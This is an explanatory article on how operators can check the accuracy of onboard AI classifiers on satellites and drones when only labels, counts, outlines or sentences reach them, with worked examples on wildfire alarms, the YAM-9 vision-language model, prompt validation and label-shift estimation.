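# Verifying Onboard AI Classifications When Only Compressed Outputs Reach the Operator

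## What the operator receives and what it leaves undetermined

Onboard classification means running a trained model on the device that collects the data, before anything leaves the device. Satellites do this with pictures of fires and ships, drones with thermal video, and ocean gliders with recordings of whales. The model classifies the raw input, which may be an image, a sound or another signal. The device then sends a compressed output, such as a label, a count, a position, an outline or a sentence. The operator, the person or organisation that receives these messages and acts on them, often never sees the raw input.

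Onboard classification is more than twenty years old. *The Next Era for Earth Observation Spacecraft* (Rijlaarsdam, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) lists BIRD, a German satellite launched in 2001 with a neural-network chip, in its survey. In June 2002, BIRD separated water from land and located a hotspot on board. The paper also reports that nobody had yet taken the technique beyond limited demonstrations into long-term operation. That has begun to change. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects wildfires in orbit and sends down alerts, deployed on nine thermal-infrared satellites of the Munich company OroraTech.

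### Why devices send answers instead of data

The most obvious reason that only compressed outputs reach the operator is the narrow link. AMARO, a ship detector that the German Aerospace Center flew on a light aircraft over the mouth of the Elbe in April 2018, sent its results through the Iridium satellite network in messages of around 300 bytes. Willburger, Schwenk and Brauchle (2020), in *AMARO*, report paying about $20 a month for 12 kilobytes, or 40 messages. They also cite another team's ship detector, which reduced a 90-megabyte image to less than one megabyte. Over AMARO's link, sending the full image would have taken 300,000 messages and cost about $150,000.

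Newer satellites face the same constraint on a different scale. CogniSAT-6, a small satellite launched by Ubotica and Open Cosmos in March 2024, has a slow but nearly always available link through other satellites. *Leveraging Commercial Assets, Edge Computing, and Near Real-Time Communications* (Chien, Candela and colleagues, 2024) describes sending "knowledge rather than data" over this link. CogniSAT-6's nominal scene is 19 km square at about 5 m per pixel, or about 14 million pixels, and its camera can record 32 spectral bands. Even at one byte per value, a scene with all 32 bands takes up roughly 460 megabytes. Drones over a wildfire may have only a long-range radio that carries kilobits per second, and *Belief-Aware Scheduling for Predictive Wildfire Hazard Mapping under Sparse-Window Telemetry* (2026) starts from the fact that they cannot forward every thermal frame. The saving of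 "up to 80%" given in UN-SPIDER's *AI-Enabled Onboard Edge Computing for Satellite Intelligence in Disaster Management* is for one manufacturer's own platform and may not hold for others.

Onboard processing can also deliver results sooner. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) reports that a flood map detailed enough for rescue teams can take up to 48 hours if the images must first be sent to the ground. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.6 km a second and stays above a burning region for only a few minutes, as *Clockwork* (2026) points out, and it may not pass a ground station for some time afterwards. For the Italian IRIDE programme, *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (2026) says that burnt-area maps made on board would arrive within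 minutes or hours. OroraTech aims for under 10 minutes from overpass to alert, which Rötzer and colleagues cite as the direct reason for running the model in orbit.

Electrical power limits both the radio and the computer. The Iridium antenna on AMARO's aircraft used about 10 W. OroraTech's onboard computer runs in a 10 W mode, and the AI board on CogniSAT-6 peaks at 3.5 W. Limits like these make the answers worse than they might be. OroraTech's model is tiny (0.91 megabytes for the most accurate version). It uses uncalibrated readings from one infrared band to save time, and the computer has no room to store earlier frames for comparison.

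### The kinds of compressed output

The shortest output an operator can receive is a single label. eoPortal's *Onboard Data Processing* describes how PhiSat-1, which the European Space Agency launched in 2020, screened its images for cloud so that it needed to downlink only selected ones. One bit per image is enough for this kind of label.

A count takes a few more bits. Computer Weekly's *Ubotica claims further breakthroughs in live earth satellite intelligence* gives the company's figures for two CogniSAT-6 images: 142 ships outside the port of Khor Fakkan in the United Arab Emirates and 37 near Galveston, Texas. Errors can cancel in a count. If there were 142 ships off Khor Fakkan, and the model missed 12 of them and marked 12 rocks as ships, the total would still be correct.

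A separate record for each object is easier to check. Each ship report from CogniSAT-6 gives longitude, latitude, length, width, orientation and a confidence score, which would easily fit into one 300-byte message. The score is the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Somebody has to choose the threshold that turns the score into a yes or a no, and objects below the reporting threshold don't appear in the messages.

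An outline shows the operator an area's shape as well as its location. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues put a flood-mapping model called WorldFloods on *Dauntless David*, a spacecraft that carries smaller satellites to their orbits. The model labelled each pixel as land, water or cloud, and software converted the labelled areas into polygons. The resulting file was on average about 400 times smaller than the image. For one full tile of 10,980 by 10,980 pixels, which the satellite processed in orbit, the ratio was 4,886, but the team had picked that tile for its simple bodies of water, so 400 is the better guide. Sending a class for every pixel saves less. *Towards global flood mapping onboard low cost satellites with machine learning* estimates a factor of 100 for sending a two-bit map instead of 49 channels of 12 bits each, although the reduction from 588 bits per pixel to 2 would by itself give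 a factor of nearly 300.

Some maps also omit features below a set size. The IRIDE burnt-area maps have a resolution of 3 m and a minimum mapping unit of 3 hectares, so they leave out a burn scar that covers 3,000 pixels. A sentence in ordinary language is the loosest form of output. It may combine claims about what is present, how much there is and where it is, and each claim can be wrong separately.

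### One table of wildfire alarms

Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 scenes in a season, 200 of which contain a fire. It sends an alarm for each scene in which its model detects a fire.

| | Fire | No fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Silence | 20 | 9,680 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all scenes that contain a fire, which is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of real fires that lead to an alarm, which is 180 out of 200, or 90%; the other 20 are misses. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which is 180 out of 300, or 60%. One minus precision, here 40%, is the false detection rate used in studies of whale detectors. This rate is easily confused with the false positive rate, the share of fire-free scenes that lead to an alarm. Both have the 120 false alarms as the numerator, but the false positive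 rate divides them by the 9,800 scenes without fire, which gives 1.2%.

Accuracy, the share of all scenes that the system classifies correctly, is of little use for rare events. It is 98.6% in the table, but a satellite that never sent an alarm would reach 98%. The problem is worse for single pixels, because fire accounts for only 0.018% of the valid pixels in OroraTech's training data. A model that marked every pixel as fire-free would be right 99.98% of the time.

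Precision depends on the base rate even when the detector stays the same. If only 20 of the 10,000 scenes had contained a fire, the same recall and false positive rate would have produced 18 correct alarms and 122 false ones, a precision of 13%. Each of the 839 scenes in OroraTech's data set contains at least one confirmed fire, but many scenes under a working satellite contain none, so precision in service may well be lower than in the test.

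Reported accuracy also depends on what is counted. Rötzer and colleagues treat each connected patch of fire pixels as one event. An event counts as detected if the model marks any of its pixels, and a patch the model marks is a false positive if it overlaps no real one. Their best model scores 0.744 on the harmonic mean of event precision and event recall. A recall of 90% with a precision of 63% would give about that score, but so would the reverse, in which case the model would miss more than a third of the fires.

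Bias means that errors are more common for some places, conditions or classes than for others. If half of the 200 fires burn in forest and half in grassland, and all 20 misses are in grassland, then overall recall is 90%, but recall is 100% in forest and 80% in grassland. OroraTech's model also has uneven errors. Sunlight glinting off reflective surfaces can resemble a weak fire and cause false alarms, and small or faint fires are hard for the model to detect.

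Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the correct answers, that can alter accuracy. For example, the atmosphere or the season may change, a sensor may age, or farmers may start burning their fields at a different time of year.

### Two seasons with the same 300 alarms

The operator receives only the table's right-hand column, which shows 300 alarms and 9,700 silences. A season with very different numbers in the rest of the table would fit those totals equally well.

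| | Mild season | Severe season |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms received | 300 | 300 |
| Fires | 200 | 600 |
| Fires caught | 180 | 270 |
| False alarms | 120 | 30 |
| Fires missed | 20 | 330 |
| Base rate | 2% | 6% |
| Recall | 90% | 45% |
| Precision | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1.2% | 0.3% |

Even if the messages from the two seasons are identical, including the positions and scores, the operator cannot tell whether 20 fires went unreported or 330. If the severe season comes the year after the mild one, recall halves while the number of alarms stays the same.

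The reason is a matter of counting unknowns. The alarm rate follows from the other quantities by

alarm rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

The rate of positive classifications equals recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate). This is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.0122 × 0.98 in the mild season and 0.45 × 0.06 + 0.0032 × 0.94 in the severe season, both about 0.03. The operator observes this rate but doesn't know recall, the false positive rate or the base rate. They can calculate the base rate only if they have the other two from another source and those values still hold.

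### Alarms have an address and silences do not

Visiting the scenes with alarms would distinguish these two seasons, since 180 of the alarms are real in the mild one and 270 in the severe one. It would not determine recall. If the crews find 180 fires, the system could have missed 20, for a recall of 90%, or 420, for a recall of 30%. An operator who checks every alarm knows precision exactly, but the number of misses could still be anywhere from zero to 9,700.

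An alarm gives the operator a place and time to check. AMARO's users could request a one-bit black-and-white thumbnail of a reported ship, which arrived in one to three messages. They could not do the same for a ship the system failed to report, because they would not know where to look.

After the AMARO flight, Willburger and colleagues went through the pictures and found that 23 of the 26 reported ships were real, a precision of 88%, and that AMARO had missed none. On three occasions, it had split one ship into two. Thumbnails of the 26 reports might have been enough to calculate precision, but checking for misses required the images in which AMARO had reported nothing. The team had those images because the camera had its own computer for recording raw data. The AMARO computer classified the images in memory and stored none of them.

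When the raw inputs are gone, an independent record of what was there may help verify the classifications. Rötzer and colleagues compared the detections of OroraTech's model in one scene with those from VIIRS, an established satellite instrument, taken within ten minutes. Both detected 103 clusters of fire, while VIIRS detected a further 33 and the model a further 3. Without VIIRS, an operator would have had the model's 106 clusters and no sign of the other 33. Taking VIIRS as the truth would give the model a recall of 76% and a precision of 97%, but its 3 extra clusters coincide with clear heat signals and may be fires too small or too brief for VIIRS to detect. The comparison cannot reveal fires that both instruments missed.

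The operator may also receive no detections for reasons unrelated to classification. AMARO left 25 of about 2,570 thermal images unprocessed during the main part of its flight, and at one point the Iridium connection passed no messages in either direction for half an hour. About a fifth of the pixels in OroraTech's data are invalid and are ignored in the model's training and scoring. AMARO's operators partly addressed this problem by having the system report every ten minutes how many images it had taken. These reports use very little bandwidth and help distinguish an empty sea from a failed camera, but not from a model that fails to detect ships.

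### How much a run of correct checks proves

An operator who checks a few answers and finds them all correct has learned less than it may seem. Let p be the true error rate and n the number of answers, chosen at random, that the operator checks. The chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

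After two correct checks, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 78%. A system with that error rate would still pass both checks about one time in twenty. The limit falls to 26% after ten correct checks, 9.5% after thirty, 3% after a hundred, and about 1% after three hundred. Beyond about thirty checks, 3/n is a good approximation, where n is the number of checks.

By this formula, AMARO's "no ships missed" would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%, even if all 23 confirmed reports had been of different ships. That limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent random draws, and these ships all came from one shipping lane within three quarters of an hour. They are poor evidence about another sea or season. The formula also assumes that whoever does the checking is always right.

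The limit applies only to the group from which the checks are drawn. Three hundred alarms that all turn out to be real fires limit the share of false alarms to 1%, but they don't limit the number of missed fires. Three hundred silent scenes, drawn at random and found to contain no fire, would still leave room for about 96 missed fires among the 9,700 silent scenes. Looking for bias requires more checks, since 300 spread evenly over ten regions are only 30 per region, which puts the limit for any one region back at 9.5%. Checks also go out of date when there is drift, because last year's sample limits only last year's error rate.

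### Four questions that need separate evidence

Error rates describe the final answers, which can be wrong because of faults at several stages. An operator may want to know whether the intended model ran, whether it ran correctly, whether the sensor data was sound, and whether the answer was true. Evidence about one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

Operators replace models in orbit, so it may be uncertain which model produced an output. On *Dauntless David*, the team uploaded new weights (the numbers that training produces) after launch, and a command specified which model to use and the directory of its weights. A command with an old directory name could have run the wrong model and still produced polygons in the usual format.

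Correct execution means that the device computed what the model specifies. Radiation can alter the result in orbit, and so can converting the model to less precise arithmetic, which engineers often have to do before the onboard chip can run it. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues processed the same stored tile in orbit and on a similar computer on the ground, and the two water maps agreed on more than 99.99% of pixels. In a tile of 120 million pixels, that leaves at most about 12,000 differences, which is negligible for mapping a flood. But fires fill only about 0.01% of the pixels in OroraTech's test data, so the same rate of disagreement could in principle include every fire pixel in an image. Correct answers are also weak evidence of correct execution. A satellite whose classifier had crashed would never send an alarm, and it would still be right about 98% of the scenes in the mild season.

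A model may also run as designed on a defective image. OroraTech's raw images contain stripes from the sensor, and those from CogniSAT-6 have misaligned colour bands. Images from the camera on *Dauntless David* darken towards the edges (vignetting), and the flood model falsely marked water in the corner where this defect is visible.

Even when the model, the computation and the camera all work as intended, the operator still cannot tell whether the classification is correct. WorldFloods was trained on images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite with calibrated sensors and a resolution of 10 m. The camera on *Dauntless David* resembles a webcam and has a resolution of about 1 km. When Mateo-Garcia and colleagues applied a version of the model trained on Sentinel-2's visible colours to a picture from this camera, the result was mostly random noise. The cause was largely a domain gap, a difference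 between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Even a perfect match between the outputs of the computer in orbit and its twin on the ground would not have revealed this gap. The team downloaded four pictures, labelled land, water and cloud by hand, and trained new models, which performed about as well on this camera's images as the old ones had on Sentinel-2's. An operator who received only polygons would have had much less information to work with. Noisy maps produce more complicated polygons and larger files, so the size of the message might have raised suspicion, but a winding river or a broken flood plain also makes the file larger.

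## YAM-9: a satellite that reports in sentences

On 16 April 2026, the satellite YAM-9 ran a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. Delfa Victoria and colleagues (2026) write in *NAVI-Orbital* that they believe no satellite had done this entirely on board before. YAM-9 belongs to Loft Orbital, which developed the NAVI-Orbital software with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The model was Google DeepMind's Gemma 3, which comes in versions small enough to run on a laptop.

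The fire and flood models on earlier satellites choose from a short, fixed list of answers. YAM-9's operator can ask for something nobody had in mind at launch and receive a description in plain English. This flexibility makes the answers harder to score.

### From prompt to description

The operator first writes a prompt in ordinary English and uplinks it. The news site ScienceAlert gives "find me all the railway hubs in this country" as an example. Fernholz (2026), in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*, reports that the software identified areas of interest in response to such queries.

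Three programs run on board. An orchestrator chooses the next step. After the satellite takes a picture, a detector passes it with the prompt to Gemma 3, which classifies the scene and describes what it contains and how its features relate to one another. A dialogue agent then lets the operator ask follow-up questions about the results. All three programs run on a small Nvidia processor, the Jetson Orin AGX, according to Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time*. The pictures go into the model uncorrected, and nobody had trained Gemma 3 on images from YAM-9's camera.

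*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model works. The model cuts the image into patches and encodes them as visual tokens, which are strings of numbers. It processes these together with the prompt's tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. Because the prompt and the image enter the same computation, changing either can change the answer.

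The reply is much smaller than the input. Huang and colleagues ran another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 2B, on two satellites, with about 32,000 input tokens and 64 output tokens per request. Sixty-four tokens are about 50 English words, which would roughly fill one of AMARO's 300-byte messages. A follow-up question and its answer might take another message each way, so a conversation with the satellite requires transmitting very little data.

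### 88% on the ground and two captures in orbit

The accuracy figure in Delfa Victoria and colleagues' abstract comes from a test on the ground. Gemma 3 classified 7,960 images from the AID benchmark into categories such as beach, mountains and residential areas. It got 88.16% right and made about 940 errors. With this many images, chance accounts for less than one percentage point either way in the accuracy for similar images.

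The benchmark is much less informative about YAM-9. Its images come from other cameras, and the flood model on *Dauntless David* did badly on a camera it was not trained for. Gemma 3 was trained on a far wider variety of pictures than that flood model, which may make it more robust, but only a test on YAM-9's own images could establish this. Somebody also selected the benchmark images. If they left out ambiguous scenes, such as a half-built suburb or a beach under thin cloud, a working satellite would face harder pictures than the benchmark contains.

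An average over all categories can also hide bias. The model could have scored 88% while misclassifying every image in three categories of 300 images each.

The team also tested the software on a Flatsat, a working copy of a satellite's electronics laid out on a bench. Such a test can show that the programs start, fit into memory and pass results to one another, but not how the model will respond to pictures the flight camera has not yet taken.

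YAM-9 had made two live captures by July 2026, when ScienceAlert reported on the project. Neither the abstract nor the article gives a score for them or mentions whether the pictures were sent down with the text. Even if both descriptions were perfect, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be 78%.

Loft Orbital (2026) announced on 23 June that it would host more JPL software under a NASA-funded project called FAME. Demonstrations are planned from June 2026, with deployments on more satellites in 2027 and 2028, according to the industry association APSCC (2026). Whether these flights produce better evidence of accuracy will depend on how many raw images the team downloads and labels.

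Huang and colleagues ran a larger deployment to investigate a different problem. Over 72 hours, they sent 25 requests to each of their two satellites. The satellites cut power to the computer or restarted it 91 times, affecting 41 of the 50 requests, but the system saved enough of its progress to complete all 50. This is strong evidence that a vision-language model can finish its work in orbit despite interruptions. Their account of the deployment gives no score for the answers, so all 50 could have been wrong.

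Delfa Victoria and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts, which are requests worded to make a model misbehave, and ScienceAlert quotes them as describing their findings as "a feasibility result rather than as a robustness characterization". The live captures also demonstrate only feasibility. They show that the system can take a picture and describe it in orbit, which nobody had demonstrated before, but they cannot show how often the description is right.

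### From scene labels to rare events

Loft Orbital hopes that an operator will eventually be able to ask a satellite like YAM-9 to watch a coastline for oil spills, for example, and have it report only when it finds something. An accuracy of 88% over many categories gives little idea of how well this would work.

Suppose that 20 of 10,000 coastal scenes contain an oil spill and that the model detects 88% of them, or about 18. If the model answers a yes-or-no question about oil and is wrong on 12% of the clean scenes, it will send about 1,200 false alarms, and its precision will be 1.5%. If it instead chooses among twenty categories and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nineteen wrong ones, it will label only about 63 clean scenes as oil spills, and its precision will be 22%. Accuracy is 88% in both cases. The operator needs the false positive rate for the actual request to judge how likely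 an alarm is to be correct.

Oil spills may also be harder to recognise than beaches. *OmniEarth* (2026), a benchmark with 9,295 images and 28 tasks that include counting and locating objects, found limitations in fine-grained understanding, reasoning and robustness across 19 vision-language models. Wang (2025), in *VISO*, concludes that existing models of this type "cannot be directly applied" to Earth observation because satellite images differ so much from ordinary photographs. The 88% on AID suggests this is too pessimistic for naming a whole scene, but *VISO* is about detecting individual objects, which is closer to a lookout's task.

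### The claims inside a sentence

The satellite might send the description "A harbour with about a dozen ships, north of a residential area." This sentence contains at least four claims, about the harbour, the number of ships, the houses and the direction. The benchmark figure covers only claims that name the scene. If each of the four claims had an 88% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole sentence would be right only 60% of the time.

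Somebody also has to decide which descriptions count as correct. If there are nine ships, "about a dozen" may be acceptable to a port authority planning its week but wrong for a coastguard looking for a missing boat. The operator settles such questions once for fixed labels, before scoring begins, but they come up again with every new phrasing in free text, and two people checking the same sentence may disagree.

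Omissions are a bigger problem. The description of the harbour doesn't mention smoke, which could mean that there was none, that the model failed to detect it, or that the model left it out of a short summary. A report with a field for smoke would at least require the model to give an answer. The operator can't count silences in free text, because there is no list of things the description should have covered. Somebody has to turn the sentences back into categories before anyone can fill in the table of alarms and silences from the previous section.

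One way to address this is to send a structured record as well. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes a system tested on the ground with real onboard hardware. A detector produces a machine-readable record, and a language model can add a summary for the operator. The record is the authoritative result, and the operator can shorten or drop the summary without affecting it. This also suits urgent work, because the detector took only 2–3% of the total time, while the first word of the summary took an average of 16 seconds to appear in one setting and 29 in another. Errors are much easier to count in records than in sentences, though records are no more likely to be correct.

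### A new prompt makes a new classifier

To get a satellite to recognise something new, operators used to have to write command sequences, revalidate the onboard software and uplink new programs. Delfa Victoria and colleagues argue that with NAVI-Orbital, they can edit a prompt and upload it instead, which is faster and doesn't require knowing how to write command sequences. This does save work, but the old validation step gave people a chance to notice if a new detector didn't work.

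A new prompt needs its own validation, even though it leaves the software and the model's weights unchanged. The answer depends on the weights, the picture and the prompt together, so a different prompt will produce a different set of answers from the same pictures. Recall and the false positive rate therefore apply only to a particular combination of model and prompt. For example, a score for sorting scenes into beaches and mountains does not carry over to a request for railway hubs.

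An experiment on inspecting spacecraft shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Welsh, Putane and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision–Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection*, used a model called SAM3 to outline parts of satellites in photographs, keeping its weights fixed and varying only the prompt. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. They counted an outline as correct if its overlap with the true outline was at least half of the area the two covered together.

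The model scored 0.367 on solar arrays when a short prompt named only the part, and 0.580 when the prompt also described where the part was. For the main body of the spacecraft, adding a description of its shape ("boxy or cylindrical") raised the score from 0.267 to 0.485. However, very long prompts reduced recall. Welsh and colleagues found that the prompt's wording made a bigger difference than adjusting thresholds or cleaning up the outlines afterwards.

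They could choose the better prompts because they had 1,433 development images with 8,141 outlined parts. An operator without labelled images would have received outlines from both prompts but had no such basis for choosing between them. On 129 separate test images, even the final prompts scored only 0.221 for antennas and 0.081 for thrusters, compared with 0.639 for bodies and 0.598 for solar arrays. Someone who had seen the prompts work on large parts could easily have expected too much of them on small ones.

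The body's score also rose from 0.485 on the development images to 0.639 on the test images. If both scores are for the same wording, changing the images made about 70% as much difference as improving the prompt, which suggests that even a tested prompt doesn't have one fixed accuracy. The experiment covers only one model, four parts and pictures of spacecraft rather than of the Earth. SAM3 draws outlines, while Gemma 3 writes text, so the effect may be much larger or smaller on YAM-9.

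Welsh and colleagues recommend validating prompts before flight. This works for requests the operator can foresee, but prompts are useful mainly because they allow requests nobody foresaw. It might be more practical to treat each new prompt as a new model and test it on the ground with labelled images from the satellite's own camera before uplinking it. Only the initial set of images would need to be downlinked.

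When labelled images are not available, comparing the old prompt with the new one can still help. *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT* (Joukhadar, 2026) describes updating a model in flight on a small satellite and comparing its outputs on the same images before and after the update. An operator could do the same with two wordings of one yes-or-no question. Wherever the two answers differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If the prompts disagree on 3% of the images, their error rates across all the images can differ by at most three percentage points. If the old prompt has a known error rate of 5%, the new prompt's is therefore between 2% and 8%. But if fires appear in 2% of scenes, the new prompt could miss every fire the old one detected and still stay within those three points. The comparison also doesn't help with a request that has no tested predecessor.

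Changing the prompt also makes drift harder to notice. If an operator rewords a request in June and receives twice as many alarms in July, the cause may be the summer or the new wording. Recording the exact prompt with every answer would at least show when the classifier changed, and running both prompts side by side for a few weeks would help separate the two causes.

### Asking the same model again

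Since the satellite can hold a conversation, an operator who doubts an answer might ask again, but whether this helps depends on why the answer was wrong.

A language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the software always picks the most probable one, the same picture and prompt should produce the same text every time. If the operator repeats the question and gets a different answer, that would suggest a hardware fault, such as a bit flipped by radiation, but an identical answer would be no evidence that the description is true. If the software picks tokens partly at random, answers can vary, and the variation shows how close the model was to answering differently.

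Suppose the operator asks the same yes-or-no question three times, and each answer has a 12% chance of being wrong. The table compares two cases. In the first, the errors are independent. In the second, the model is wrong every time on 10% of the pictures and makes random errors on the others about 2% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer wrong | 12% | 12% |
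| Majority of three wrong | 4% | 10% |
| Three answers not unanimous | 32% | 6% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.3% | 10.6% |

Asking three times is very effective when errors are independent, and unanimous answers are then almost always right, but it hardly helps when most errors are shared. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the answers don't share, so the operator would see much less of it in the second case, 6% instead of 32%, and might conclude that this system was more reliable.

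The model's answers are likely to share errors because they all come from the same image and the same trained model. Glare that makes a patch of sea look like an oil slick will be there each time the model processes the image. Asking again also won't help if the training data contained too few pictures of railway hubs. If the earlier description stays in the conversation, the model's answer to a follow-up question will depend partly on that description. A dialogue agent that worked only from the description could not correct it.

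Asking a question in several wordings does not necessarily work better than asking it in one, because the answers may not be independent. Welsh and colleagues combined several prompts for the same part of a spacecraft, which produced more false positives, did not improve recall, and lowered the overall score. This suggests that parts missed with one wording were mostly missed with the others too, while each wording added false detections of its own. They tested SAM3, which does not answer in sentences, so this is indirect evidence about Gemma 3.

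Asking the model how confident it is raises a similar problem, because the reply "I am 90% sure" is more text from the same model. The phrase would be informative if about 90% of the answers that came with it were right, but the operator needs the correct answers to find out. If a team checked 100 such answers and found 60 correct, it could read "90%" as 60%, and the phrase would be useful despite being badly overstated. This conversion would hold only for the prompt and camera the team had tested. A camera defect could produce a wrong answer with high stated confidence, since the same misleading pixels influence both.

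Stated confidence may still help an operator decide which pictures to download first, even if the percentages are wrong, as long as less confident answers are wrong more often. Repeating questions also has a drawback, mainly the extra computing time. On the satellites that Huang and colleagues used, a typical three-minute session processed only 8 frames, and running the model raised the temperature of one computer from 45°C to the 55°C limit in 48 seconds. Asking every question three times could reduce the session to two or three frames, although keeping the processed image in memory would make the reduction smaller.

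A follow-up question is more useful when the operator can check the answer elsewhere. If the operator asks "Where is the ship, and how long is it?", they can compare the answer with a port's records or another satellite's picture. Asking "Are you sure there is a ship?" produces another opinion from the same source.

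## Experiments that estimate accuracy and drift from predictions alone

An operator can learn more from thousands of a model's answers together than from asking it twice about one picture. A label and a score for every input take up little bandwidth, and researchers have developed several ways to estimate from them whether the inputs have changed and how often the model is wrong. In some experiments these estimates came within three percentage points of the truth, and in others they were off by 30. How close they come depends mostly on whether the method's assumption about what has stayed the same is correct.

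### Testing for a change in the alarms

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. In the training data, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and for several months the model predicts it for about 0.1% of new patients. Then, in one week in January, it predicts pneumonia for 5%. The X-rays must have changed, because the model has not, but the doctors cannot tell from the predictions alone whether there is an epidemic or the model has started to make more mistakes.

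Suppose a satellite operator's wildfire detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and 5% of scenes contain a fire. The alarm rate is then 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064, or 640 alarms in 10,000 scenes. If scenes are independent, 95% of batches of that size will produce between about 592 and 688 alarms. If the next 10,000 scenes produce 1,080, something has almost certainly changed.

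Changes are harder to detect over shorter periods. In a week with 200 scenes, the normal range is about 6 to 20 alarms, and the changed system would send about 22 on average, so a weekly test would miss the change about four times in ten. Lipton and colleagues point out that looking further back makes the estimate more precise but less current. Neighbouring scenes may also show the same large fire, which makes the normal range wider than calculated here. Frequent testing also produces more false alerts, and an operator who tests every day at the 5% level can expect about 18 a year.

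Scores can reveal changes that don't affect the number of alarms. If a sensor becomes noisier, fires that used to score 0.95 may score 0.70, but a satellite with a threshold of 0.50 would still report them all. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of scores by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 20% of last year's scores and 35% of this year's are below 0.1, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The test also needs scores from scenes that raised no alarm, which satellites that report only detections don't send. A histogram with 20 two-byte counts would summarize those scores in 40 bytes.

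Lipton and colleagues tried the test on handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation sets but not from the test set, then compared the model's outputs on the validation and test sets. When they removed half of the fives, testing the outputs was more likely to detect the change than a leading statistical test on the images. The output test also improved when they trained the model for longer. The compressed outputs may therefore be better evidence than the raw inputs of a change in how common the classes are, because it is easier to compare a single number per image than hundreds of pixels.

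### Calculating a base rate from the alarm rate

If recall and the false positive rate are still 0.90 and 0.02, the operator can go further and work out the base rate from the alarm rate q:

base rate = (q − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = (q − 0.02) / 0.88

An alarm rate of 0.064 gives a base rate of 5%, and 0.108 gives 10%. By this formula, the rise from 640 to 1,080 alarms means fires have become twice as common.

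Lipton and colleagues call the general version black-box shift estimation because it requires only the model's outputs. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator for screening tests in 1966. With more than two classes, the operator first runs the model on labelled images and records how often it gives each label to images of each true class, in a table called the confusion matrix. The operator then counts the labels that arrive in service and solves a set of linear equations, one per class, for the new class proportions.

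The method assumes label shift, which means that classes may become more or less common but the images within each class stay the same. Fires may become more common, for example, but scenes with and without fire must look like the earlier ones. Every class that occurs in service must also occur in the labelled data. A model with only land, water and cloud classes would therefore give misleading proportions over fresh snow.

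The model also has to distinguish the classes reasonably well. With a recall of 0.50 and a false positive rate of 0.40, the denominator would be 0.10 instead of 0.88, and a chance change of one percentage point in the alarm rate would move the estimated base rate by ten percentage points. Even for a good detector, the estimate is sensitive to errors in the rates that the operator measured before launch. If the false positive rate is actually 0.03, an alarm rate of 0.064 corresponds to a base rate of 3.9% instead of 5%.

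Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. With a false positive rate of 2%, for example, an alarm rate of 1% produces a negative base rate. Lipton and colleagues set negative values to zero when they use the results to retrain a model. This is sensible if the values are due to chance, but an operator should look at them first, because an alarm rate well below 2% over thousands of scenes means that the false positive rate is no longer 2%.

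Newer methods improve the calculation but keep the label-shift assumption. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cites earlier findings that an iterative method based on calibrated scores is much more accurate than one based on the confusion matrix, and reports a further improvement on handwritten digits and small photographs. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) addresses how to narrow the margin of error, and its test data also include news articles and street scenes. Lipton and colleagues created their shifts by resampling the classes, so the assumption was true by construction. Such experiments are good evidence that the equations work when the only change is that fires have become more common, but they give no evidence that this is what has happened under a particular satellite.

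### Three explanations for 1,080 alarms

The base rate may not have changed. If it is still 5% and recall is still 0.90, a false positive rate of about 6.6% also produces an alarm rate of 0.108. More sun glint or a noisier sensor could raise the false positive rate to that level.

A third possibility is covariate shift, in which some kinds of input become more common but each input is as likely to show a fire as before. This might happen if the operator schedules more passes over dry forest. In the simplest version, 70% of alarms are still correct and 0.5% of silent scenes still contain a fire. The table gives the results for 10,000 scenes.

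| What stays the same | Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed fires | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the rise) | 5% | 450 | 190 | 50 | 2.4% |
| Recall and false positive rate | 10% | 900 | 180 | 100 | 2.8% |
| Meaning of an alarm and of a silence | 8.1% | 759 | 321 | 48 | 3.7% |
| Base rate and recall | 5% | 450 | 630 | 50 | 6.8% |

The operator receives 1,080 alarms in all three cases after the rise. They should send more crews if fires have doubled, but repair the detector instead if false alarms have more than tripled. More analysis of the alarm rate would not show which has happened, but checking a few dozen alarms on the ground would usually distinguish a precision of 83% from one of 42%.

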